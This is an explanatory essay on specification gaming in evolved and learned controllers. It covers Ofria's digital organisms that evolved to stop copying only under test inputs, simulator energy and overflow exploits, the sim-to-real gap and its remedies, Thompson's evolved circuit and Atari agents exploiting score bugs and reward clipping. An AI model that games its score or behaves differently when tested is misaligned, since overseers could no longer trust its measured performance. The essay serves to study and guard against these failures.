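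Lehman and colleagues do not report a third measure, and it is not obvious what it should have been. Scoring the rise of the centre of gravity above its starting height would give nothing to the tower or the somersault, but a creature that started folded up could score by standing, much as Taylor and Massey's creatures gained distance by unfolding. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, the somersaulting pole might still score something, because its foot can leave the ground before its head lands. A person judges a jump by a combination of pushing off, leaving the ground and raising the whole body, and each of these measures captures only one of them.

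### Regularities in the trials

Even a correct fitness formula can measure the wrong thing if the trials are too predictable. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills while it learns new ones. They presented simulated animals with a series of edible and poisonous objects, and rewarded or punished the animals for eating them. Connections in each animal's network could change during its life, so the animal could learn from this feedback which objects were safe.

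The researchers had already closed one loophole by randomly reassigning edibility in every generation, so that evolution could not build the right answers into the networks from birth. According to Lehman and colleagues, a paper all three researchers co-authored, some high-scoring networks still had almost no connections, ignored most of their senses, and seemed to tell food from poison without perceiving either.

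The problem arose because food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by using its most recent reward to switch between eating and refusing. This rule needs no information about the objects and works equally well whichever ones are poisonous. When the order is random and half the objects are edible, alternating is right only half the time, while a network that has learned which objects are edible does as well as before. The researchers randomised the order, which easily solved the problem. They had suspected something was wrong because the networks were so small that nobody could see how they could be learning.

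Charles Ofria faced a harder version of this problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer and compete for its resources. Nobody scores them, and the ones that copy themselves fastest take over. Ofria's organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain computational tasks. He wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations, so he needed to stop the copying rate from improving.

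Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, placed the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. The copying rate stayed constant at first, as planned, and then began to rise again.

Ofria eventually noticed that he was giving every organism in the test environment the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly when they received others, so they looked dead in the test and passed it. This did not require any organism to have a notion of a test, because the system deleted every mutant whose improvement showed on the test inputs, and only improvements that did not show there could spread.

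He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks only at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed could copy faster afterwards.

Repeating the test would have caught more of these organisms, but each extra test would have caught fewer than the last. If an organism performs the task with probability $q$ on each run, $n$ independent tests catch it with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. Ten tests catch an organism with $q = 0.5$ more than 99.9% of the time, but one with $q = 0.05$ only 40% of the time. An organism that rarely performs the task gains little from it, but a large population keeps producing mutants, and the small gains accumulate.

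Ofria finally fixed the problem by removing the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the real environment and deleted any organism as soon as it would have out-copied its ancestors. Organisms could no longer benefit from behaving differently during a test. This method is suitable when fast copying does no harm before the program deletes the organism. It would be much riskier for a braking system, where a fault could cause harm before it was detected.

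### Free energy from a numerical method

The exploits described so far would have worked just as well in a perfect simulator. Others depended on inaccurate physics. Sims's swimmers are the clearest example because one can calculate where their energy came from.

A simulator computes the forces at one instant, moves everything forward by a short time step and repeats. The simplest way to do this, Euler's method, treats velocity and force as constant during each step. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims initially used this method, and that it worked well for typical movements but accumulated errors in fast ones. Some creatures exploited these errors by twitching small body parts rapidly, which gave them extra energy and let them swim at speeds that no real animal of that build could reach.

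The simplest system that shows the effect is a weight on a spring, with unit mass, position $x$, velocity $v$ and angular frequency $\omega$. The spring pulls the weight back with acceleration $-\omega^2 x$. One Euler step of length $h$ gives

$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

The energy before the step is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. After the step it is

$$E' = \tfrac12\left[(v - h\omega^2 x)^2 + \omega^2(x + hv)^2\right]$$

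Multiplying out the squares produces two cross terms, $-2h\omega^2xv$ and $+2h\omega^2xv$, which cancel. What remains is

$$E' = (1 + \omega^2h^2)\,E$$

A frictionless spring conserves its energy, but the simulated spring gains energy at every step, by an amount that depends on the square of the frequency. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 4% a second at $\omega = 2$ radians per second (about one swing every three seconds), which is too little to notice in a short trial. At $\omega = 20$ (about three swings a second), it grows about fiftyfold each second.

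In water, drag removes energy and can hide the error. If a drag force of $-cv$ also acts on the weight, the average growth factor per step becomes $1 - ch + \omega^2h^2$, as long as the drag is weak enough for the weight to swing. The motion dies away when $\omega^2 h$ is less than $c$ and builds up when it is more. The table shows the energy left after one second, as a multiple of the starting energy, for a step of 0.01 seconds.

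| Angular frequency (rad/s) | Without drag | With drag, $c = 1$ per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 19 |

The correct value would be 1 in the first results column and about 0.37 in the second. A programmer who watched a slow paddle come to rest in this water would see nothing wrong. A search that tried faster and faster movements would find nothing useful until it passed 10 radians per second, after which each increase in frequency would bring a large gain.

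The oscillator is only an illustration, whereas Sims's simulator modelled creatures with many joints and muscles. Lehman and colleagues don't report his time step or the frequency of the twitching. The calculation also leaves out how a creature turns a growing vibration into forward motion, but it does explain why the exploit used quick movements of small parts, which are easy to shake fast.

Better numerical methods nearly eliminate the error. A standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which samples the forces several times within each step, changes the fast oscillator's energy by less than 0.01% a second at the same step size. The simulator Sims described in print in 1994 used a method from this family that also estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error is too large. The Euler version must therefore have been an earlier one, which is consistent with the account that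 he patched it. In the later version, the swimmers used flippers, tails and snake-like undulations. Sims warned at the time that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding errors. He thought evolution was an amusing way to debug a physics program, but not necessarily a practical one.

### Contacts and time steps

Controllers can also exploit errors in how a simulator handles collisions. Two simulated bodies usually overlap slightly before the program detects contact, and it must then calculate how hard and in which direction to push them apart. In Sims's jumping experiments, some creatures struck two of their own body parts together at the corners, which triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. Others travelled by hitting themselves with their own paddles, because the program did not conserve momentum correctly. In reality,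 forces between the parts of a body cannot move its centre of mass. After Sims fixed these errors too, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes. Some cubes swelled and shrank like muscle, and others were passive and either soft or stiff. Each robot's score was the distance it travelled in a fixed time. To save computing time, the simulator set its time step using the rule of thumb that robots with more cubes are less stable and need shorter steps.

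The search exploited the rule that gave smaller robots a longer time step by shrinking robots to a few cubes. These robots vibrated, and their feet sank into the floor between time steps. The physics engine responded with a push that sent them drifting quickly across the floor.

By a rough calculation, a foot moving down at 1 m/s can sink up to 1 mm into the ground during a time step of 0.001 seconds, and up to 10 mm during one of 0.01 seconds. If the physics engine pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a time step ten times as long can supply a hundred times as much spurious energy per contact.

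Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping on ground contact and changed how the time step was calculated. The same system produced realistic gaits, including an inchworm crawl driven by opposing muscles and a gallop on long, thin limbs with bone-like supports. The original time-step rule was in a sense the most serious mistake, because a robot's design affected how accurately it was simulated. The search could therefore increase the error by changing the design, whereas a fixed step that is too coarse gives similar robots similar errors.

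Taylor and Massey simulated creatures with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. Despite limits on joint forces, some creatures evolved movements too violent for the physics engine to resolve at that step size. Numerical errors built up until the body exploded and its parts flew off in random directions. A shorter step would have made the simulation more stable but slower. Taylor and Massey instead counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped any trial that passed a threshold. They also checked throughout for impossible speeds. Later versions of the software were more stable, but they found weaknesses in every physics engine they tried and expected evolution to run into them almost inevitably.

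That was around 2000. Simulators have improved since, but contact errors persisted. Krakovna and colleagues list a simulated walking robot from 2019 that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

### An aircraft that stops without force

The case closest to a safety-critical system involved very large numbers. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the equipment that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the braking pressure on them. The controller had to stop the aircraft quickly without overstressing the airframe, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

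Feldt looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm and found none, so he suspected the physics simulator. The controllers were braking with enormous force. The calculated force was too large for the computer to store, so it rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, so it would store a force of 65,600 units as 64. The evaluator treated the zero as an absence of strain and gave a perfect score. On a real aircraft, the same controller would have caused enormous strain, roughly the opposite of what Feldt wanted.

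The search succeeded so early and so well that it revealed the exploit. Similarly, a sudden run of perfect scores exposed the evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers. Noticing an exploit this way requires knowing how hard the problem ought to be, and it would not have worked if the bug had improved the score by only 10%.

A designer can sometimes do better by working out in advance what no controller could achieve. Take an aircraft of 10 tonnes that lands at 60 m/s and has 100 m in which to stop. Whatever the software does, the average deceleration must be at least

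$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{60^2}{2 \times 100} = 18\ \text{m/s}^2$$

which is nearly twice the acceleration of gravity and takes an average force of 180,000 newtons. If a simulation reports that such an aircraft stopped within 100 m under a smaller force, the simulation is wrong. A check of this kind would probably have rejected Feldt's controllers without anyone having thought of overflow. For the swimmers and the vibrating robots, the program could have compared the energy of the moving body with the work that its muscles had done. Such checks only catch behaviour that breaks a known law, so Sims's falling towers and Krcah's somersaulting poles would have passed.

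Lehman and colleagues report that the episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to find software bugs and refine software requirements, and that this became important early work for what is now called search-based software engineering. They do not describe how he repaired the simulator.

Patching a simulator does not always stop the exploitation. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow, ball-shaped molecules called buckyballs. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, and the search minimised the energy that the model predicted. It placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, while Punch's team questioned why the model allowed it. After the physicists patched the model, the search found another low-energy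 arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

This looks like the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since nobody had needed the model to be accurate for atoms on top of one another. After the two failures, the physicists had little reason to expect that a third patch would be the last one needed.

### An arm with a dead motor

One odd behaviour revealed a bug but was not an exploit. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, which had to reach a target point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before.

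When the researchers watched the robot arm, they saw that its main motor was broken, so it could not turn directly towards targets far from its starting position. The evolved controller slowly bent the elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot slightly. It repeated this until the arm reached the target. A person on a swivel chair can turn with similar jerks while their feet are off the floor.

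The score was accurate in this case, because the controller had to bring the arm to the target and did. The bug made the task harder, and the evolved movement compensated for it, much as another robot arm in the collection coped with a disabled gripper by forcing it open against a box. Whether a real OSCAR-6 with a broken motor could move this way would depend on the friction in its base, so the trick is not a proven emergency procedure. A search that finds a way around a fault can also hide it. The final controllers reached their targets, and the only sign of the bug in the numbers was the extra time evolution had needed.

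## How much of the simulated performance survives on real hardware?

Nobody knows whether a physical OSCAR-6 with a dead motor could have jerked its way to the target as the simulated one did. The same doubt applies to most controllers evolved in a simulator. The reality gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the real machine.

### Measuring the gap on a walking robot

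Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, compared gaits in simulation and on a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers between 0 and 1 defined each gait, one setting the resting posture of the legs and the other how far they swung. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the winning controllers covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the robot, or 32% as much. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm on the robot, so some winners transferred far better than others.

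Each gait was set by only two numbers, so the team could map the whole range. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and another 5,500 on the physical robot, about 15 hours of walking, not counting resets. With three numbers, the same density of trials would take about 400,000. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and seemed to have only one important peak. The high-scoring areas of the two maps overlapped in just one small zone. In one corner of the map, gaits scored very well in simulation and very badly on the robot.

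In the zone of overlap, however, many gaits looked similar in simulation and in reality and covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was therefore accurate for some gaits and inaccurate for others, and the search had often settled on gaits that were simulated inaccurately.

### Two causes of the gap

A simulator can be wrong in roughly the same way for every controller. If it overstated every distance by 200 mm, the ranking of the controllers would not change, so the search would still pick the best one. The designer would overestimate that controller's performance, but a few trials on the robot would reveal the error, and subtracting 200 mm would correct it.

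The more harmful cause is that errors differ between controllers and the search moves towards the ones with the most favourable errors. Let $\Delta(c)$ be the simulated score of controller $c$ minus its real score. The gap for the winner $c^*$ is then

$$\Delta(c^*) = \bar\Delta + \left[\Delta(c^*) - \bar\Delta\right]$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average over all the controllers that the search could have chosen. The first term measures how wrong the simulator is in general, and the bracket measures how much worse it is at the place the search ended up. An engineer can estimate both by running some randomly chosen controllers on the robot as well as the winner.

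The gap between simulated and real performance is likely to be large for legged robots. Mouret and colleagues explain that contact models are not accurate enough to reproduce slipping, and that small errors grow quickly in gaits that keep the robot off balance. These gaits are often the fastest in simulation. Engineers who design a gait by hand mostly know which effects their simulator gets wrong and avoid relying on them, but a search can use this knowledge only if someone builds it into the score.

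### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the part of the gap that comes from searching on too few versions of a simulator. They assume that nobody knows the exact friction, masses and delays of the real machine. The designer can treat these quantities, written together as $\xi$, as random and draw $n$ versions of the simulator, $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$. A controller with parameters $\theta$ then gets the average score

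$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)$$

while its true value is $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\theta, \xi)]$, the average over every possible version. The simulation optimisation bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

or the winning score that a search can expect to see, minus the best average that any controller could really achieve.

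The bias cannot be negative. Let $\theta^*$ be the truly best controller. On any set of simulators, the winner scores at least as much as $\theta^*$, because the search takes the maximum. Over many sets, the score of $\theta^*$ averages $J(\theta^*)$, because it was not selected for its scores on those sets, so the winner's average is at least $J(\theta^*)$. This is the optimiser's curse with simulators in place of estimates.

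The bias also shrinks, or at least does not grow, as $n$ rises. Leaving out each of $n+1$ simulators in turn gives $n+1$ smaller sets of size $n$. A controller's average score on the full set equals the mean of its average scores on the smaller sets. A search on the full set must choose one controller, but separate searches on the smaller sets can choose a different one for each, so their scores are on average at least as high.

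An invented example shows both effects. A robot will walk on a floor that is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Controller A scores 10 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, B does the reverse, and C scores 8 on both, so their true averages are 5, 5 and 8. The table gives the expected results when a search picks whichever controller scores best on $n$ randomly drawn floors.

| Simulated floors | Winner's simulated score | Bias | Winner's true average |
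|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 7.8 |

With one floor, the search always picks a specialist. The designer sees a score of 10 but gets 5, a disappointment of 5. The bias accounts for 2 points of this, and the other 3 are what Muratore and colleagues call the optimality gap, the difference in true value between the best controller and the chosen one.

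All of this assumes that the real machine is one of the possible versions. If the robot in the example runs on a thick carpet unlike either simulated floor, the controller could fail even if the bias is zero. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this assumption for a real system.

### Hiding the simulator's errors in noise

The oldest of the three main remedies is to add random noise to the simulated sensors and motors, so that a controller cannot depend on details of the simulation. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise to add. They were partly responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones.

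The researchers used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They first measured how the real sensors and wheels behaved and fitted a mathematical model to the measurements. Then they evolved neural networks in simulation for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, at three noise levels: none, the level observed on the robot, and double that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, each with 1,000 evaluations and lasting about 40 minutes to an hour. Finally, they loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and gave each network two marks out of 10, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely its behaviour on the robot matched the simulation.

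| Task and mark | No noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles: quality | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Obstacles: match with reality | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Lamp: quality | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Lamp: match with reality | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The observed level was best on all four measures. The exact figures mean little because the marks were subjective and each average comes from five networks, but individual cases clearly show the two ways of failing.

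In a simulation without noise, one network avoided obstacles by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, so the simulated robot circled the room indefinitely and scored well. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it could not repeat that circuit. The network ignored the sensors on one side, which had not mattered on the simulated circuit, so the real robot ran into things.

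Evolution under double noise produced a network that depended on the noise. It used two light sensors, each controlling the opposite wheel, much like the textbook design that Watson and Ficici's spinning robots outperformed. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were only just lit, and neither reading was high enough to count as a positive input. In simulation, random noise occasionally raised both readings at once and drove the robot forward. The real Khepera, with less noise, jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

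This depends sharply on the noise level. Suppose each reading lies two standard deviations of the real noise below the threshold, and the noise is normally distributed. A reading then crosses the threshold 2.3% of the time, and two independent readings cross together in 0.05% of updates. At ten updates a second, that happens about once every three minutes. If the simulator doubles the noise, the threshold is only one standard deviation away, so each reading crosses 16% of the time and both cross together about every four seconds. A 20-second trial in the simulator would then contain about five pushes forward, while a real trial would usually contain none.

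Seth evolved a homing behaviour for a simulated Khepera and found that high noise promoted more complex behaviour and could speed up evolution. This result is about evolution in simulation, so it does not conflict with the finding that excess noise harms transfer.

The method's main drawback is the work of measuring and modelling the robot. Jakobi and colleagues chose a robot that is probably much easier to simulate than most, and still had trouble modelling the interference between its infrared and ambient-light sensing. They expected the approach to quickly become impractical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex. Jakobi later proposed hiding every badly modelled effect in an "envelope of noise", and had some success with a six-legged robot. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for choosing what to make noisy and by how much, so each new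 robot needs a lot of trial and error.

### Learning where to trust the simulator

Mouret and colleagues left the simulator as it was and tried to keep the search within the gaits that it handles accurately. They call this the transferability approach. It adds a second objective, an estimate of how closely the simulated and real behaviour of a candidate would agree. For the four-legged robot, it worked as follows:

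1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in simulation for 200 generations.
2. Run a few gaits on the real robot before the search starts. Every 20 generations after that, run one more, choosing the gait that differs most from the rest of the population.
3. Compare the robot's path in simulation with its path in reality. The closer they are, the higher the gait's transferability.
4. Estimate the transferability of every untested gait from the tested ones, giving more weight to those that behave similarly in simulation. The comparison uses three simulated quantities: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
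5. Select for both distance and estimated transferability. At the end, take the fastest gait whose estimate exceeds a threshold set by the user.

The whole procedure used about ten real trials and roughly 8,000 simulated ones. Its gaits covered similar distances in simulation and in reality, and they went significantly further on the robot than those from any alternative the team tried. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one solution found with the approach walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, or 92% as far.

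The alternatives included evolving directly on the robot with 20 trials and evolving in simulation before making ten small adjustments on the robot. The adjustments helped, but the final gaits remained much worse, presumably because the search had started them in the wrong part of the map. Another alternative used the real trials to estimate the distance itself and did no better than evolving directly on the robot. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting distance from a few trials amounts to learning the physics of a walking robot, whereas a simple rule may be enough to predict when the simulator will fail. For example, a limit on the frequency of movement might exclude many bad gaits. It would also have excluded the rapid twitching that gave Sims's swimmers free energy.

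The approach sacrifices some performance. The best possible gait in simulation and the best possible gait in reality each covered about 1,500 mm, but the approach found neither. It avoids all gaits that the simulator models inaccurately, including those that work better in reality than in simulation.

The transferability estimate is also a proxy, and a search that maximises it could in principle find gaits for which it is too high. Testing a new gait every 20 generations limits this, because each test corrects the estimate near the current population. With only about ten tests, though, much of the estimate must be guesswork. The experiment also involved only two adjustable numbers. The team reports similar results in a second experiment, based on a maze task from Jakobi. Koos and colleagues also used the approach for damage recovery on a six-legged robot, and other researchers have applied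 it to a walking humanoid.

### Randomising the physics

Domain randomisation, the most recent of the three remedies, trains a controller on many versions of the simulator with different masses, friction coefficients, delays and other physical constants, so the controller has to do well on average over all of them. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), the idea predates deep learning, contrary to common belief. The main difference the review identifies between recent methods and early work such as Jakobi's is that recent methods change the simulator's own parameters.

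Muratore and colleagues tested it on two laboratory rigs. The Ball-Balancer uses two motors to tilt a plate and bring a ball to the plate's centre. The Cart-Pole uses a motor to move a cart along a rail and keep a pole upright. They trained neural networks with reinforcement learning rather than evolution, but the bias formula applies to any method that maximises a simulated score.

One controller learned in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values and solved both tasks there. On the real machines, it succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the ball and none of the 10 with the pole. Controllers from two methods that randomised the simulated physics succeeded in most cases without training on the real machines. The trials were short, at four seconds for the ball and eight for the pole.

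One of those two methods, which Muratore and colleagues devised themselves, also estimates when to stop training:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate controller on it.
2. Draw several new sets, and train a separate reference controller on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference controller on the simulators that the reference was trained on, with the same starting positions and the same random noise for both.
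4. Estimate an upper limit for the average advantage of the reference controllers. If it is too large, the candidate depends too much on its own set. Increase the number of simulators and start again.

With ten reference controllers, each round takes eleven training runs, one for the controller that might be used and ten for checking it. If every run uses the same amount of simulated experience, about 91% of the total goes into checking. The check also covers only the range of physics the designer chose to simulate.

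For all controllers, performance dropped more from simulation to reality on the Cart-Pole than on the Ball-Balancer. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to unmodelled effects between the rail and a worn plastic gear on the cart. If the simulator has no parameter for gear wear, varying its other parameters may still make a controller robust enough to cope, but this isn't guaranteed.

Choosing the ranges raises much the same problem as choosing Jakobi's noise level. A narrow range may not include the real machine, while a wide one can require the controller to handle conditions it will never meet. The other randomised method in the experiment gave extra weight to the hardest simulators, such as those with low friction, and its controllers did worse under normal conditions as a result. Designers can narrow the ranges with measurements from the real machine, but that brings back some of the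 expense that simulation was meant to avoid. According to the 2021 review, published work rarely discusses the details of randomisation, although they are crucial.

By 2019, Muratore and colleagues could list several tasks in which randomised training had carried over to real hardware, including turning a cube in a robot hand, opening a drawer and flying a drone from camera images. These tasks are much harder than driving a Khepera towards a lamp. But a list of successes does not give a success rate, and simulators and training methods have changed since. The experiments are better evidence of what makes transfer easy or hard than of how often it works in 2026. Slow movements and well-measured parts made transfer easier, while slipping feet and worn gears made it harder.

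### Evolving on the hardware itself

Evaluating every candidate on the real device eliminates the simulator's errors, but things can still go wrong. The clearest example is an electronic circuit, not a robot controller, that Thompson (1996) evolved this way in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change at any time. He evolved the settings of a 10 × 10 corner of cells, 1,800 bits in all. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but he provided none. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, whereas a cycle of the slower wave lasts a thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to measure times about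 200,000 times longer than its parts' own delays, which many people thought impossible.

In each evaluation, the circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an analogue device added up the output voltage during each burst. With $i_t$ for the total during burst $t$, the score was

$$\frac{1}{10}\left| k_1 \sum_{t \in \text{1 kHz}} i_t - k_2 \sum_{t \in \text{10 kHz}} i_t \right|$$

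The absolute value let the circuit use either voltage for either tone. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by less than 1%, but the difference was essential because the measuring device responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. With equal constants, a circuit that passed its input straight to its output earned a small score, and the population got stuck on such circuits. Thompson set the constants so that these circuits scored zero. Evaluating on real hardware removed the simulator, but the score still depended on flawed measuring equipment.

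A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 ran for 5,000 generations. Each evaluation took five seconds, and the full run took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

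Thompson then fixed the cells' outputs at constant values, one after another, to find out which cells mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of these, including one that was critical, had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet performance suffered when he fixed them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers try to keep such effects out of a circuit, and ordinary logic simulators don't model them.

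The circuit worked perfectly across the temperatures the chip had been exposed to during evolution, a range of about 10 °C centred on roughly 31 °C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. The circuit's timing depended entirely on the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

He also suspected that the circuit depended on peculiarities of that chip, but he did not try a second one. He loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, where the previously best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, evolution had restored perfect performance in the new corner.

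The circuit did everything the test required on the actual device, but the test did not include other chips or an unheated laboratory in the evening. A physical trial accurately measures performance under the conditions in which it takes place. Evolving on one chip resembles training in one simulator because those conditions are only a sample of the ones in which people will use the device.

Thompson's proposed solution was in effect domain randomisation with real parts. He planned to test every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would need more equipment, but it would not slow evolution down because the chips could run at the same time. He was not certain it would work, since he could not expose the circuits to every possible combination of conditions.

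## What have searches exploited in video games?

Thompson evolved his circuit on the chip that would run it. Similarly, a search for a controller that plays a video game can run the game itself instead of a model of it, so an inaccurate simulation of the world can't explain any strange behaviour.

Games are a clean test of specification gaming for other reasons too. A game has a built-in score, so the experimenter does not have to invent one. Its programmers usually finished the code long before anyone ran an optimiser on it. Players also know what the designers wanted. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, and moves to the next level when the whole pyramid has changed. A controller that collects points without moving on is plainly not playing as the designers intended. Experimenters may not mind such exploits, though. Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed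 their evolution strategy's exploits among their paper's contributions.

An exploit can use the game's rules, its code or the emulator, which is the program that runs old console games on a modern computer. If it uses the rules, the game runs as programmed, but the points come from something other than good play. A code exploit depends on a programming mistake in the game and, unlike an emulator exploit, would also work on the original console.

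### Eight Atari games

Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose eight games of varying difficulty: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Beam Rider, Enduro, Seaquest, Alien and Q\*bert. Their network received the last four processed screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and chose a joystick action every fourth frame. A game ended when the network had lost every life or made 25,000 decisions, about 28 minutes of play. They trained three networks per game, and each then played 30 evaluation games that differed only in how long the network had to wait at the start, up to 30 actions.

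Two details of the set-up left room for unusual strategies. The researchers let training games continue after the first death, where many experiments end them, so that networks could learn strategies that spanned several lives. They also left the rewards at their original size, whereas other researchers often clip each reward to between −1 and 1.

Without reward clipping, the networks favoured whatever scored the most points, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. The best Space Invaders network hit the mother ship every time it crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, the network picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appeared to score points by killing them, but it could not detect when the invincibility ended.

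Reward clipping introduces flaws that are not in the game's own scoring. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes a Bowling agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that learned to avoid strikes and spares. The game gives a single reward of 300 for a perfect series of strikes, but the experimenters' code clipped it to 1, so the agent earned more by knocking the pins down one at a time.

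### Two ways to score at Q\*bert

The table gives each Q\*bert run's average score and standard deviation over 30 evaluation games after the full training time. The right-hand column shows Salimans and colleagues' variant, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues reimplemented for comparison.

| Run | Plain evolution strategy | Salimans variant |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
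| Worst | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The plain strategy found two exploits. In one, the network collects some points and then stops advancing through the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. The network earns points for the kill, then comes back and repeats this over and over.

The published accounts disagree about whether the player loses a life by jumping. The original paper by Chrabaszcz and colleagues reports that the player does, but that the kill brings enough points to earn another. The later collection by Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, reports that a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. If the first account is right, the network exploited the game's rules, since the game awarded the extra life as programmed; if the second is right, it exploited an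 error in the code. The later account is probably a correction, because it would be unusual for a game to award a life for every kill. Watching the life counter in the emulator would settle the matter.

The other exploit is certainly a bug. When the network completes the first level in a particular way, the platforms start to blink and the game does not move on to the second level. The network then hops around, apparently at random, while the score rises quickly to nearly a million by the time limit. Nobody seems to have known about this bug. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, were unaware of it after decades of play.

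The exploit worked only some of the time. The network got a low score in 22 of the 30 evaluation games, so its average of 263,242 doesn't represent its score in any single game. If the successes all scored about the same, and so did the failures, the average and standard deviation imply roughly 970,000 to 980,000 points for a success and a few thousand for a failure. The best network of the Salimans variant scored 12,775 every time, so it would have outscored the first network in most games, even though the first network's average was about 20 times as high.

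Selection put little pressure on the network to become more reliable. If every copy could trigger the bug from 8 of 30 starting delays, about 213 of the 798 copies would score close to a million in each generation, more than four times as many as the 50 chosen as parents. A copy that succeeded from every start would have been more likely to become a parent, but it could not have outranked copies that had been lucky with their starting delay.

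### Playing by the rules

A search can exploit a game without a bug if the rules offer an easy source of points. In Bank Heist, an agent trained by Toromanoff and colleagues discovered that a bonus reappeared whenever the agent changed level, so it collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. The researchers saw very similar loops in four other games. The loops earned points steadily but slowly, and the agents never reached a good score. These agents learned by reinforcement learning, so this weakness is not limited to evolution.

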